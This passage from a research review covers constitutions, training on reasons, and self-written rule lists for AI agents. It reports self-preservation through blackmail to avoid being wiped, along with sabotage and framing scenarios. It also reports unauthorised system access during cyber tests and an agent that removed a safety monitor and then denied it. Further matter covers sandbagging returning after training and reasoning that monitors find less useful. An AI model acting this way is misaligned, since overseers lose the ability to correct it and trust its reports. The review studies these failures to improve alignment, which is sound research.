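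| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 → 13.3 | 16.9 → 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 → 2.9 | 13.8 → 7.7 |

The researchers deliberately chose unusual principles, such as using gentle humour or referring to major events in US history. With a standard constitution about being helpful, honest and harmless, GPT-4.1-mini already violated few principles. Reflect lowered its violation rate only from 0.27% to 0.20%, while using 3.7 times as many tokens.

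Following a principle more closely doesn't always improve the answer. When a user asked for ways to harm people through online harassment, GPT-4.1-mini refused and suggested ways to encourage empathy. It then marked this answer down for lacking humour, and its revision compared an internet troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on revised answers. Its average score without principles in the prompt rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. But Reflect could work less well with the fine-tuned models than with an ordinary one. Bell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to mention principles by name, which made their answers look compliant when the models evaluated them.

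Reasoning models can instead consider the rules before they answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, tested this on 1,500 prompts in five settings, including children's stories and biochemical procedures. Each setting has about ten safety rules and ten rules about helpful behaviour. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other answer gets:

score = 0.3 + 0.7 × share of behaviour rules followed

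A refusal that follows none of the behaviour rules scores 0.3, while a safe answer that follows three-quarters of them scores 0.825.

Align3 works in three steps within a single chain of thought. The model first reasons with the behaviour rules in view. When it is about to stop thinking, the method inserts the safety rules and has the model correct its reasoning. The model then checks everything against the full list of rules before it answers. Align3 raised the average score of Qwen3-14B from 57.3% to 62.9% and used about 280 more tokens per answer. Making the model think longer without Align3 used the same number of tokens and left the score at 57.3%, so the gain came from how the method presented the rules.

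Zhang and colleagues also tried 15 rounds of self-review, using Self-Refine, on models that answer without a long chain of thought. This raised Qwen3-14B's score from 51.0% to 58.0% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 44.5% to 35.2%. Reviewing answers against written rules can therefore make them worse when the reviewing model is weak.

### Training the process instead of the rules

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to carry out a review like Reflect's on its own. The model writes a draft, decides whether to keep it and, if not, writes a critique and a revision, all in one response. The aim is for the model to follow principles not used in training.

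The researchers assembled 125 training principles from what people had said they want from AI. To prevent the model from memorising one constitution, they paired each prompt with 8 to 15 of these principles, chosen at random. There are more than a trillion ways to choose just eight, so the model has to read the list each time. The researchers kept another 16 principles from the same sources for testing.

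In the first of two training phases, the model wrote a draft, and GPT-4.1 decided whether to keep it and wrote any critique and revision. In one example, the draft flatly refused to help promote a separatist movement. GPT-4.1 agreed with the refusal but criticized the draft for offering no lawful alternative, and its revision suggested community forums and educational campaigns. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples, two-thirds of which contained a revision.

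The second phase used GRPO. A judge model compared the draft with an answer from a frozen copy of the original model, and compared the revision with the draft. A win counts as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, with a bonus of 2 for winning both. The real reward weights these parts and adds terms for format, length and how the final answer ranks within its group. With equal weights and without the extra terms, it works like this:

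| Draft against original model | Revision against draft | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Wins | 4 |
| Wins | No revision | 1 |
| Wins | Loses | 0 |
| Loses | Wins | 0 |

The last row closes the loophole in SCoRe's bonus, because the penalty for a poor draft equals the reward for fixing it. However, the reward for leaving a good draft alone is much smaller than the reward for improving it, which may be why the trained models revised about 97% of their drafts. Before training, the same models revised 57% of their drafts with Reflect.

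Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers on the held-out principles. Counting a tie as half a win, the five trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with their untrained versions, which had the same principles in the system prompt. This table compares them with the untrained models using Reflect:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Win rate when both revised (%) | Change in violation rate (points) | Extra length of final answer (%) |
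|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8 | 55.0 | −3.5 | 63 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5 | 58.6 | −3.6 | 134 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.2 | 64.6 | +0.3 | 163 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0 | 76.9 | −2.7 | 41 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 86.9 | 82.9 | −5.4 | 64 |

For the two Olmo models, the win rate when both methods revised is not clearly different from 50%, so much of their advantage came from revising more often. Qwen won most of its comparisons but broke principles about as often as it had with Reflect. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long as Reflect's on average, but length doesn't explain all of their wins. When both methods revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than Reflect's, Tülu still won 76% of comparisons, while Olmo 3 7B won only 45%.

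Bell and colleagues compared the judge, Claude, with 162 human annotators. Claude agreed with the human majority on 97% of the held-out comparisons between the trained model and simple prompting, but on only 61% of those between the trained model and Reflect. People still preferred the trained model's answer to Reflect's in 77% of cases, so training probably helps, but the exact win rates are less certain.

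Tülu made some of the improvement without learning from a stronger model. After the first phase alone, it won 64.4% of comparisons with Reflect. With the untrained Tülu as the judge in the second phase, it won 79.7%. This suggests that a model is better at recognising which answer follows a principle than at writing such an answer immediately.

Bell and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 7B with their own version of Constitutional AI. The Reflect-Reasoning model won 77.1% of comparisons with it on held-out principles, even when both had those principles in the prompt. On professional codes from finance and medicine, the trained models won most comparisons with Reflect, but a smaller number of them broke significantly fewer principles than Reflect did. In law, the verdicts from Claude, the judge, changed sharply with the number of principles. Qwen won 12% of comparisons with Reflect under 12 legal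 principles and 47% under the full 53. The researchers did not trust these verdicts and left law out of their main results.

The trained models refused about as many requests as before, but the share of refusals without a principled explanation or alternative fell from 18.1% to 7.5%. Tülu gave harmful help in only one of 487 answers, even with a constitution instructing it to be harmful and deceptive.

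### Effects on accuracy

Most of the evidence suggests that principles about conduct have little effect on a model's accuracy. With Reflect and its 12 unusual principles, GPT-4.1-mini scored 95.1% on GSM8K, compared with 94.7% without principles. Its score on 500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 87.6% to 85.8%. The score fell by the same amount when the principles were in the prompt but the model did not review its answers, so the review did not cause the drop.

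The choice of principles also seems to matter little for accuracy. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) aligned models to two different constitutions and found little difference on reasoning and bias benchmarks. The models did behave differently, and one put much more emphasis on ethics and safety.

The source of the training examples can affect both safety and reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested training on safety examples written by a model from a different family. This sometimes made a model safer but lowered reasoning scores in every pairing. Training a model on examples it wrote itself left its reasoning intact. More deliberation didn't always improve safety. When a small Qwen model wrote its own examples, asking it to assess the harm or the user's intent gave worse safety results than prompting it to refuse directly.

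Bell and colleagues did not test Reflect-Reasoning on mathematics, science or code, but one of their bias tests shows a large loss of accuracy. The questions come from BBQ, a benchmark that looks for stereotypes. Suppose that a passage mentions an old man and a young man and asks which of them struggled with a phone. If the passage doesn't say, the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds the missing fact, and the model should then name the man. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training:

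| Constitution in the prompt | Passage doesn't give the answer | Passage gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 → 45.1 | 86.9 → 80.0 |
| Avoid stereotypes | 92.4 → 97.0 | 48.8 → 5.4 |
| Use stereotypes | 4.5 → 98.2 | 89.4 → 10.8 |

With either constitution, the trained model answered "unknown" to nearly everything. This lowers its measured bias on questions the context doesn't answer, because a model that never names anyone can't choose by stereotype. But the constitution against stereotypes also required the model to base its answers on the context, and the model failed to do so in about 95% of the cases where the context settled the question.

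### Who decides what a principle means

On the BBQ questions, the model in effect chose between a principle about using the context and one about admitting what is unknown. Critics of written principles argue that such choices are unavoidable. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of answers from safety datasets. In some pairs, every relevant principle favoured the same answer, but in many others the principles conflicted or favoured neither, so the person or model labelling the pair had to decide. Models trained on these labels developed their own ways of deciding, which, Buyl and colleagues write, "challenges the purpose of having any principles at all".

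*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that even with a longer list of principles, someone still has to decide which one takes precedence. A company could publish an admirable list while its annotators make the real decisions out of public view.

The training principles in Reflect-Reasoning can conflict. One is that answers shouldn't refer to the model's nature or origins, and another is that the model should identify itself as an AI. A random selection of principles can include both, and the method has no explicit way to prioritize one over the other. People also disagreed about how to apply the principles. In the finance comparisons, an annotator agreed with the majority of the others only 52% of the time.

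A model that learns from people's choices instead of written principles can also miss the reasons for those choices. In an example from *Beyond Preferences*, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" An annotator preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A model might learn from this that people like detail, but the annotator explained that the shorter reply seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English".

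Razeghi accepts that discretion will remain and wants people to be able to review it, as they can review a judge's written reasons. The critiques in Reflect-Reasoning could make such review possible, since they identify the principles a draft neglected. However, the judge used in training compares only drafts, revisions and final answers, so a critique can be rewarded without giving the real reason for a change. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out final answers that don't follow from the reasoning.

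Buyl and colleagues propose measuring discretion. A developer can count how often labellers go against the principles when all the principles agree, how often one principle outweighs another, and how far a model's choices differ from people's. If obedience regularly outweighs avoiding racism, the developer can correct the priority.

Razeghi adds that such checks should use answers the model writes itself, because a fixed pair of answers can't show how often the model would have refused or asked a question instead. If 30% of a model's answers are of a kind that never appears in the test data and the rest match it, the model's true failure rate could be up to 30 percentage points higher than the measured rate.

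None of these checks covers what a model should do when two principles conflict. A developer can help by explaining why each principle exists, so that the model can consider what each is meant to protect.

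## Teaching a model the reasons behind its principles

In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic introduced a constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons for its guidance. A model that has learned the purpose of a principle may act well in situations that its training examples didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this idea by training models on different kinds of text and then testing them in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. They did not measure how well the models solved problems.

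### A test with fictional dilemmas

In the test, the model works as an agent with tools such as an email account. In one scenario, its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from a company's emails that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe the model, that the company's leaders have approved this, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle calls off the wipe. Other scenarios give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's summary of the study, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

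In most of the experiments, the researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the pre-trained models behind them. Both Claude models had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the test in 2025, so their pre-training data couldn't have included discussion of it. The researchers also ran an automated audit for a wider range of misconduct, because a better score on the test might mean only that a model had learned to pass it.

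Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model relied on what it had learned in pre-training, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in science fiction might. In one sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

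### Examples of the right choice

The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like those in the test, such as one in which an AI could sabotage a rival system to avoid being replaced. They kept about 10,000 examples in which the model declined to do anything unethical and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across the three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%.

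They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt and removed the instruction before training. The best version of this instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The model declined as before but reasoned more about its obligations. In one response, it pointed out that changing performance data would mean falsifying records and planned to argue openly for a fairer way to measure performance. Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data, to 85 million tokens, cut it to about 1%.

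The audit showed no such improvement. A developer relying on the test would therefore have thought the problem almost solved, although the model was about as likely as before to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios of this kind. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

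### Advice to people in difficulty

The most efficient training data put a person in the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a user in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid says that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network's capacity. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the time approval takes. The user asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to choose a number, because the people who run the grid, and perhaps its regulators, should weigh the risks. It suggests automating only defensive measures that are easy to reverse and keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

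Claude Sonnet 4 produced this material itself:

1. It wrote a dilemma based on part of the constitution and revised it to sound more like a real request.
2. It answered the request, with an instruction in the prompt to follow the constitution.
3. It reread the exchange beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of this advice lowered misbehaviour on the test to about 1%, which Kutasov and colleagues round to zero in their introduction. Training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test gave the same result. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the audit.

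The third step, which resembles the revisions in Constitutional AI, accounted for most of the reduction. Without it, the rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate. Leaving out the revision of the users' requests raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

The trained model also reasoned differently about Kyle. In a typical response before training, the model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but put the goal of serving American interests first. After training on advice, it considered five options and accepted the wipe, reasoning that the company's leaders had the authority to order it and that its own goal didn't justify coercion.

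### Documents and stories

Another approach changes what the model expects of an AI before it learns to be an assistant. The researchers had Claude write blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and trained a pre-trained model on them as if they were ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on general conversations. Using a large collection of documents that emphasized positive stories about AI reduced the blackmail rate from about 65% to 19%.

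Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model was already used to learning facts from documents during pre-training. Training it to answer questions about a constitution it had never seen might teach it that an assistant makes things up. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably done more than memorise it.

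In the stories, which were not about blackmail, narrators described what an AI character was thinking as it made a decision. One set of about 12,000 stories showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding this set to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

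Training on documents and then on good conversations also improved every measure in a lighter version of the audit, and the gains lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks about avoiding harm, which were the most likely to preserve the gains. Training on coding or mathematics would be a harder test. When OpenAI gave o4-mini more capabilities training after its anti-scheming training, some sandbagging came back.

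### Are the reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues believe that a model generalises better when it learns why an action is right. Suppose a model trains on thousands of cases in which an AI could sabotage a rival and doesn't. Several rules fit all of these cases, such as "leave rival systems alone", "ignore hints in staff emails" and "let people decide how their AI systems run". If the model later does a different job and finds that a safety log is slowing it down, only the last rule gives it a reason to leave the log on. Training on the choice alone doesn't favour that rule over the others, but training on an answer that explains the choice can.

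The comparison between the two sets of scenarios is the best support for this explanation. The model made the right choice in both, but the set with fuller ethical reasoning reduced misbehaviour to 3%, while the other reduced it to 15%. However, the added instruction also told the model to be honest and defer to people, so the responses may have expressed different values as well as explained them more fully. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice the same and remove or scramble the reasons. The rewriting step has the same weakness, because it could change the recommendation and tone as well as the explanation.

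Reasons alone were also not enough. Training on the 85-million-token set, which was full of ethical reasoning, led to nearly the best possible score on the test but didn't help on the audit. Training on the advice did help there, perhaps because the advice covered more varied situations. Its subject matter was still somewhat related to the test, since the researchers first told the model writing the dilemmas that they were worried about AIs taking extreme action to advance their own interests.

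More varied training data can help even without added reasons. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chat tasks about refusing harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, and varied the system prompts more. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these tasks improved scores on the dilemmas faster than training on the original tasks alone. The gain was small, but it shows that some of the earlier failures came from training that was too narrow.

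The model may also have learned what kind of character it was supposed to be, which would explain why stories helped and why the name Claude made a difference. But it had not fully taken on the character. It gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what "you" believed, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap.

The study therefore gives good evidence that varied, carefully written material works better than repeated examples of one correct choice, but weaker evidence that reasons are the main cause. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

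### How far the training carries over

According to Anthropic's summary, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. These scores are limited evidence because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Later models did not have that training, but their pre-training data could have included information about the test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other situations.

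Seven months later, another team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of the company's models, was more pessimistic. Writing for the team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which one method generalised and another didn't, but it suggests that successful generalisation is still not the norm.

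Events in the summer of 2026 support the pessimistic view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

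The willingness to cause harm for a task is close to what the blackmail test was designed to catch. Motivated reasoning is a problem for any method that relies on explanations, since a model can also use them to justify what it was going to do anyway. The model that blackmailed Kyle also gave reasons. The incidents show that a perfect score on the dilemmas doesn't guarantee good conduct. They don't show that the training Kutasov and colleagues describe failed, because Anthropic doesn't attribute the incidents to that training.

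*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some more encouraging evidence. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. But each method targeted one problem that public benchmarks already measured, and developers can't target a failure that nobody has noticed.

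Failures may also become harder to notice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The reasons in Kutasov and colleagues' conversations and scenarios were explanations addressed to the reader, with the model's separate thinking mode turned off. A model could learn to write such explanations without using them to decide what to do. Lindsey's team wants to inspect models' internal activity partly because written reasoning may not reveal when this happens.

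### OpenAI's appeal to judgement

OpenAI has also moved towards explaining the values behind its rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement where their instructions are silent. The new Model Spec groups its guidance under five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

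- **Faithfulness to human intent:** understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- **Harm minimisation:** respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable effects of an action.
- **Honesty and transparency:** being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of.
- **Human agency:** strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
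- **Care:** considering those affected, following relevant norms and doing reliable work.

Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI still sets the limits within which developers and users can direct the model. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec on the risks of letting a model use its own judgement. A model that only follows instructions literally, or seeks immediate approval, is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. The Spec also requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to say when it disagrees.

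Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in practice. It still consists mainly of principles for action, whereas Claude's constitution puts more emphasis on character. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. The sabotage scenarios had the same problem, since many rules led to the right choice. An example in which honesty, care and respect for the user's wishes all support the same answer can't teach a model which to put first when they conflict.

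The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it isn't evidence that explaining values works. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week before publishing the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

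## Guidelines drawn from a model's past mistakes

People wrote the constitution and the Model Spec, which mostly cover conduct. A model can also write its own guidelines for solving problems, based on which of its earlier attempts succeeded. These guidelines go into the prompt for later tasks, without changing the model's weights. Reflexion's notes helped a model retry a task it had just failed, whereas the systems described here build up a lasting list of guidelines.

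### From five attempts to one rule

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, imitate GRPO without changing any weights. Their method, developed mainly at the Chinese company Tencent, works like this:

1. The model attempts each problem five times, with the current list of rules in its prompt.
2. A checker marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The model summarises each attempt. If some succeeded and others failed, it compares them, with the correct answer in view, and proposes rules that would have helped.
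4. After all the problems, the model edits the list by adding, changing, merging or deleting rules. It aims for at most 32 words per rule and for strategies instead of specific calculations.
5. The next round starts with the edited list.

GRPO expresses the comparison in step 3 as a number, the advantage, while this method expresses it as advice.

The researchers ran three rounds on 100 mathematics problems, using DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a code interpreter. This produced 48 rules. Here is one in full and two in paraphrase:

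- "When constructing points on line extensions, carefully interpret directional phrases like 'beyond B'."
- If a geometry problem involves intersections, check that each solution lies within the given segments or regions and not on an extension.
- If an invariant (a quantity that no allowed move changes) seems to prove that a state is unreachable, test the argument on small cases.

Other rules look too specific to help often. One is to assume that certain points on a circle are symmetrical, which may not be true in the next problem.

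The learning took six hours and cost about $18. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 attempts at each AIME problem:

| Rules in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Written without attempting any problems | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Learned from one attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Learned from five attempts, without correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
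| Learned from five attempts, with correct answers | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Rules that the model wrote from general knowledge didn't help, so the gain came from comparing attempts and knowing the answers.

Cai and colleagues contrast the $18 they spent with the $10,000 or more that others spent on reinforcement learning for models with 32 billion parameters. This comparison overstates the benefit of the rules, because DeepSeek's much larger model already beat the trained models without any rules. Among models of similar size, training helped far more than rules. ReTool, a training method, raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, while a list of rules raised Qwen3-32B only from 29.1% to 33.5%.

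### Adding to a list instead of rewriting it

A model that rewrites all its notes after every task can lose most of them at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened with an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 steps, the notes filled 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the model's 63.7% without notes.

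Their own method, ACE, gives one model three roles. The Generator attempts tasks, the Reflector works out why attempts succeeded or failed, and the Curator writes new entries for the list. Ordinary code then adds the entries and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often the Generator marked it as helpful or harmful.

The main test was AppWorld, where an agent runs errands by writing code for simulated apps such as email and payments. After learning from 90 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 raised its average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. On normal-difficulty tasks, it rose from 53.3% to 70.3%, but only to 56.9% without incremental updates. GPT-5.1 started at a similar level, 54.2%, and reached 60.2%. In finance, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.3% at labelling figures in company filings and from 67.5% to 85.5% at calculations.

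One pass through the 90 AppWorld tasks used 39 million input tokens, about a fifth of what a competing prompt optimiser needed. Learning while answering the filing questions cost $2.90. But the list must also be included in the input for every later task, which roughly doubled the input per AppWorld task, from 172,000 to 366,000 tokens. Caching, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed, removes much of the extra cost.

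### Lessons from customer service

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether the feedback a business already collects is enough for an agent to learn from. They work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they used. Their agents handled 97 banking tasks in conversation with a customer played by another model, and could search about 700 policy documents. An automatic check then compared the bank's records with the correct result. Each agent went through all the tasks four times, keeping its memory between rounds.

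The researchers compared two grades of feedback:

- **Verdict:** The agent learns only whether it succeeded. After a success, it stores a rule of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". After a failure, it stores a warning about what to avoid, because it doesn't know what would have worked.
- **Correction:** After a failure, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions and turns it into a WHEN–THEN rule. A program rejects any rule that leaves out a critical detail.

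| Model and feedback | Average success (%) | Tasks solved at least once | Solved tasks solved again next round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4 | 13 | 61 |
| Mistral Large, verdict | 10.3 | 16 | 88 |
| Mistral Large, correction | 17.0 | 32 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8 | 40 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 39.7 | 62 | 83 |

Verdicts mainly helped Mistral repeat its successes. Corrections let it solve 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, but its results varied more from round to round. The researchers ran each condition only once and did not test Claude with verdicts alone.

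An agent given corrections receives the answer to a task and then faces the same task again, so it may simply be looking up the answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the conversation differs each time and the agent has to recognise which rule applies. That takes skill, but the first-round results suggest that the rules helped little with new tasks. Mistral solved nine tasks with memory and six without, while Claude solved 26 with memory and 22 without, even though by late in the round the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks. The researchers suggest that the tasks have too little in common for lessons to carry over. By the fourth round Mistral solved 23 and Claude 48, so the method could still be valuable to a bank whose customers often have the same problems.

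### Missing and wrong verdicts

Without correct answers, the gain from Tencent's rules on the 2025 AIME shrank from 5.4 points to 1.0. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the loss depends on what other information the agent gets. In AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code ran, ACE gained 17.0 points with correct answers and 14.8 without them. The agent gets no such signal when labelling company filings, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the model learned as it went through the questions without seeing the answers.

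The researchers also had a Reflector give deliberately harmful advice. Doing this at every step lowered accuracy on the filings to 66.7%, but doing it at every fifth step lowered it only to 76.1%, 2.2 points below the score without harmful advice. This is encouraging, though the other four steps used correct answers. A grader that repeats the same mistake could do more damage than occasional bad advice.

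The banking study doesn't settle this, because its verdicts were always right. Its instructions also forbid the agent to contradict or weaken any memory marked "VERIFIED RULE". This keeps a confident but mistaken agent from undermining good rules, but it would also protect a rule based on a wrong verdict. Spark has automatic checks that might catch such a rule, but the researchers did not test them with faulty feedback. *Hippo* (2026) warns that even one flawed lesson can cause errors in later tasks if an agent keeps retrieving it.

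### Using rules with other models and tasks

Tablan and colleagues froze the memories built from corrections and swapped them between the two models. Claude's memory raised Mistral's average success rate from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Mistral's raised Claude's from 24.8% to 31.4%. Mistral had averaged 17.0% with its own memory, but that average includes the early rounds, when the memory was nearly empty. A fairer comparison is with the fourth round, when Mistral reached 23.7%. The swapped memories also contained corrections for the tasks in the test, so the experiment shows that one model can use another's rules but doesn't show whether those rules work on new tasks.

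General strategies may transfer less well. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that prompts lose some of their benefit when moved from strong models to weak ones, although its own method reduces the loss. Cai and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not benefit even from rules they learn themselves, since QwQ-32B's score on web searches fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. But that test had 51 questions, so the score fell by only one question.

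The AIME results show that rules can carry over to new problems in the same subject. For web searches, DeepSeek learned a separate list, which raised its score from 63.2% to 67.8%. Switching lists avoids the harm that changing the weights for one subject can do to performance in another. ReTool's mathematics training lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score on the web search test from 31.9% to 18.3%.

### How a list gets worse

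*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it could already solve. After each puzzle, the model saw the correct solution and updated its lessons. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from repeated updating. In a larger test with ten runs on 33 puzzles, accuracy on a single attempt fell from 58.5% without lessons to 38.5% with them.

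Some lessons left out the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated household, lessons about moving objects misled the agent when it had to clean an object first. Other lessons were too specific to the puzzles they came from and failed on simple variations.

The researchers then restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its memory:

| What the model stores | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Lessons, rewriting old entries | 43.2 |
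| Lessons, only adding entries | 50.0 |
| Lessons, adding and deleting entries | 64.0 |
| Lessons, only adding entries and without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Full records of past solutions, no lessons | 76.6 |

These results support adding entries to the list, as ACE does, instead of rewriting it, but they also suggest that a developer should keep the original records. At least one way of using the records matched or beat ACE in five of seven comparisons across two benchmarks. However, the records grow without limit, so a long-running agent eventually has to condense or discard some.

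With newer models, the decline starts later but still happens. When Claude Sonnet 5 managed its own memory as a coding agent, accuracy on the puzzles rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48% by step 400. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%, below its score without memory. A developer could limit the damage by saving earlier versions of the list and testing each one on problems the agent hasn't learned from.

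### Reading the rules and relying on them

Anyone can read and edit a list of rules, unlike a change to a model's weights. In one example from Zhang, Lin and colleagues, a shopping agent had stored an entry that led it to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought something. Deleting that entry raised the agent's success rate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that experts could also delete outdated or incorrect entries and information that a company must remove for legal reasons. Such edits take effect on the next task, whereas a system that updates its weights every night would need more training to undo a bad lesson.

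A person still has to read the rules to review them. Tencent's 48 rules take a few minutes to read, but *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* produced prompts of up to 86,000 tokens, about as long as a novel. In the banking study, no person reviewed the rules.

A rule on the list may also have little effect on the answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by altering the memories of agents built on four systems. Replacing full records of past attempts with irrelevant ones usually lowered success sharply, but altering the condensed lessons often made little difference. Removing the lessons from ReasoningBank, which stored only lessons, hurt its performance on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols barely did. The researchers suggest that the agent may have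 benefited from having text in that place, regardless of its content. They mainly measured success, so some agents may have acted differently after the changes and still completed the task.

An example from Cai and colleagues shows that a cited rule can be misleading. Two rectangles share a line, and the task is to find the length of one segment. Without rules, the model drew the second rectangle above the line and answered 106.9. With rules, it drew the rectangle below the line and got the expected answer, 104, citing rules about staying within a segment and checking every condition. But 106.9 also passes those checks, because the problem doesn't specify which side of the line the second rectangle is on. The answer changed because the model drew the rectangle below the line, which none of the quoted rules required.

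Rules probably have more influence when they contain facts the model lacks, such as the correct actions in the banking tasks. Even then, they can do harm. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that Qwen3-32B completed without lessons but failed with them. In 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website, the lessons had distracted the model from what the user wanted. A supervisor can check a suspicious rule by running the same tasks several times with and without it.

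## A year of nightly learning

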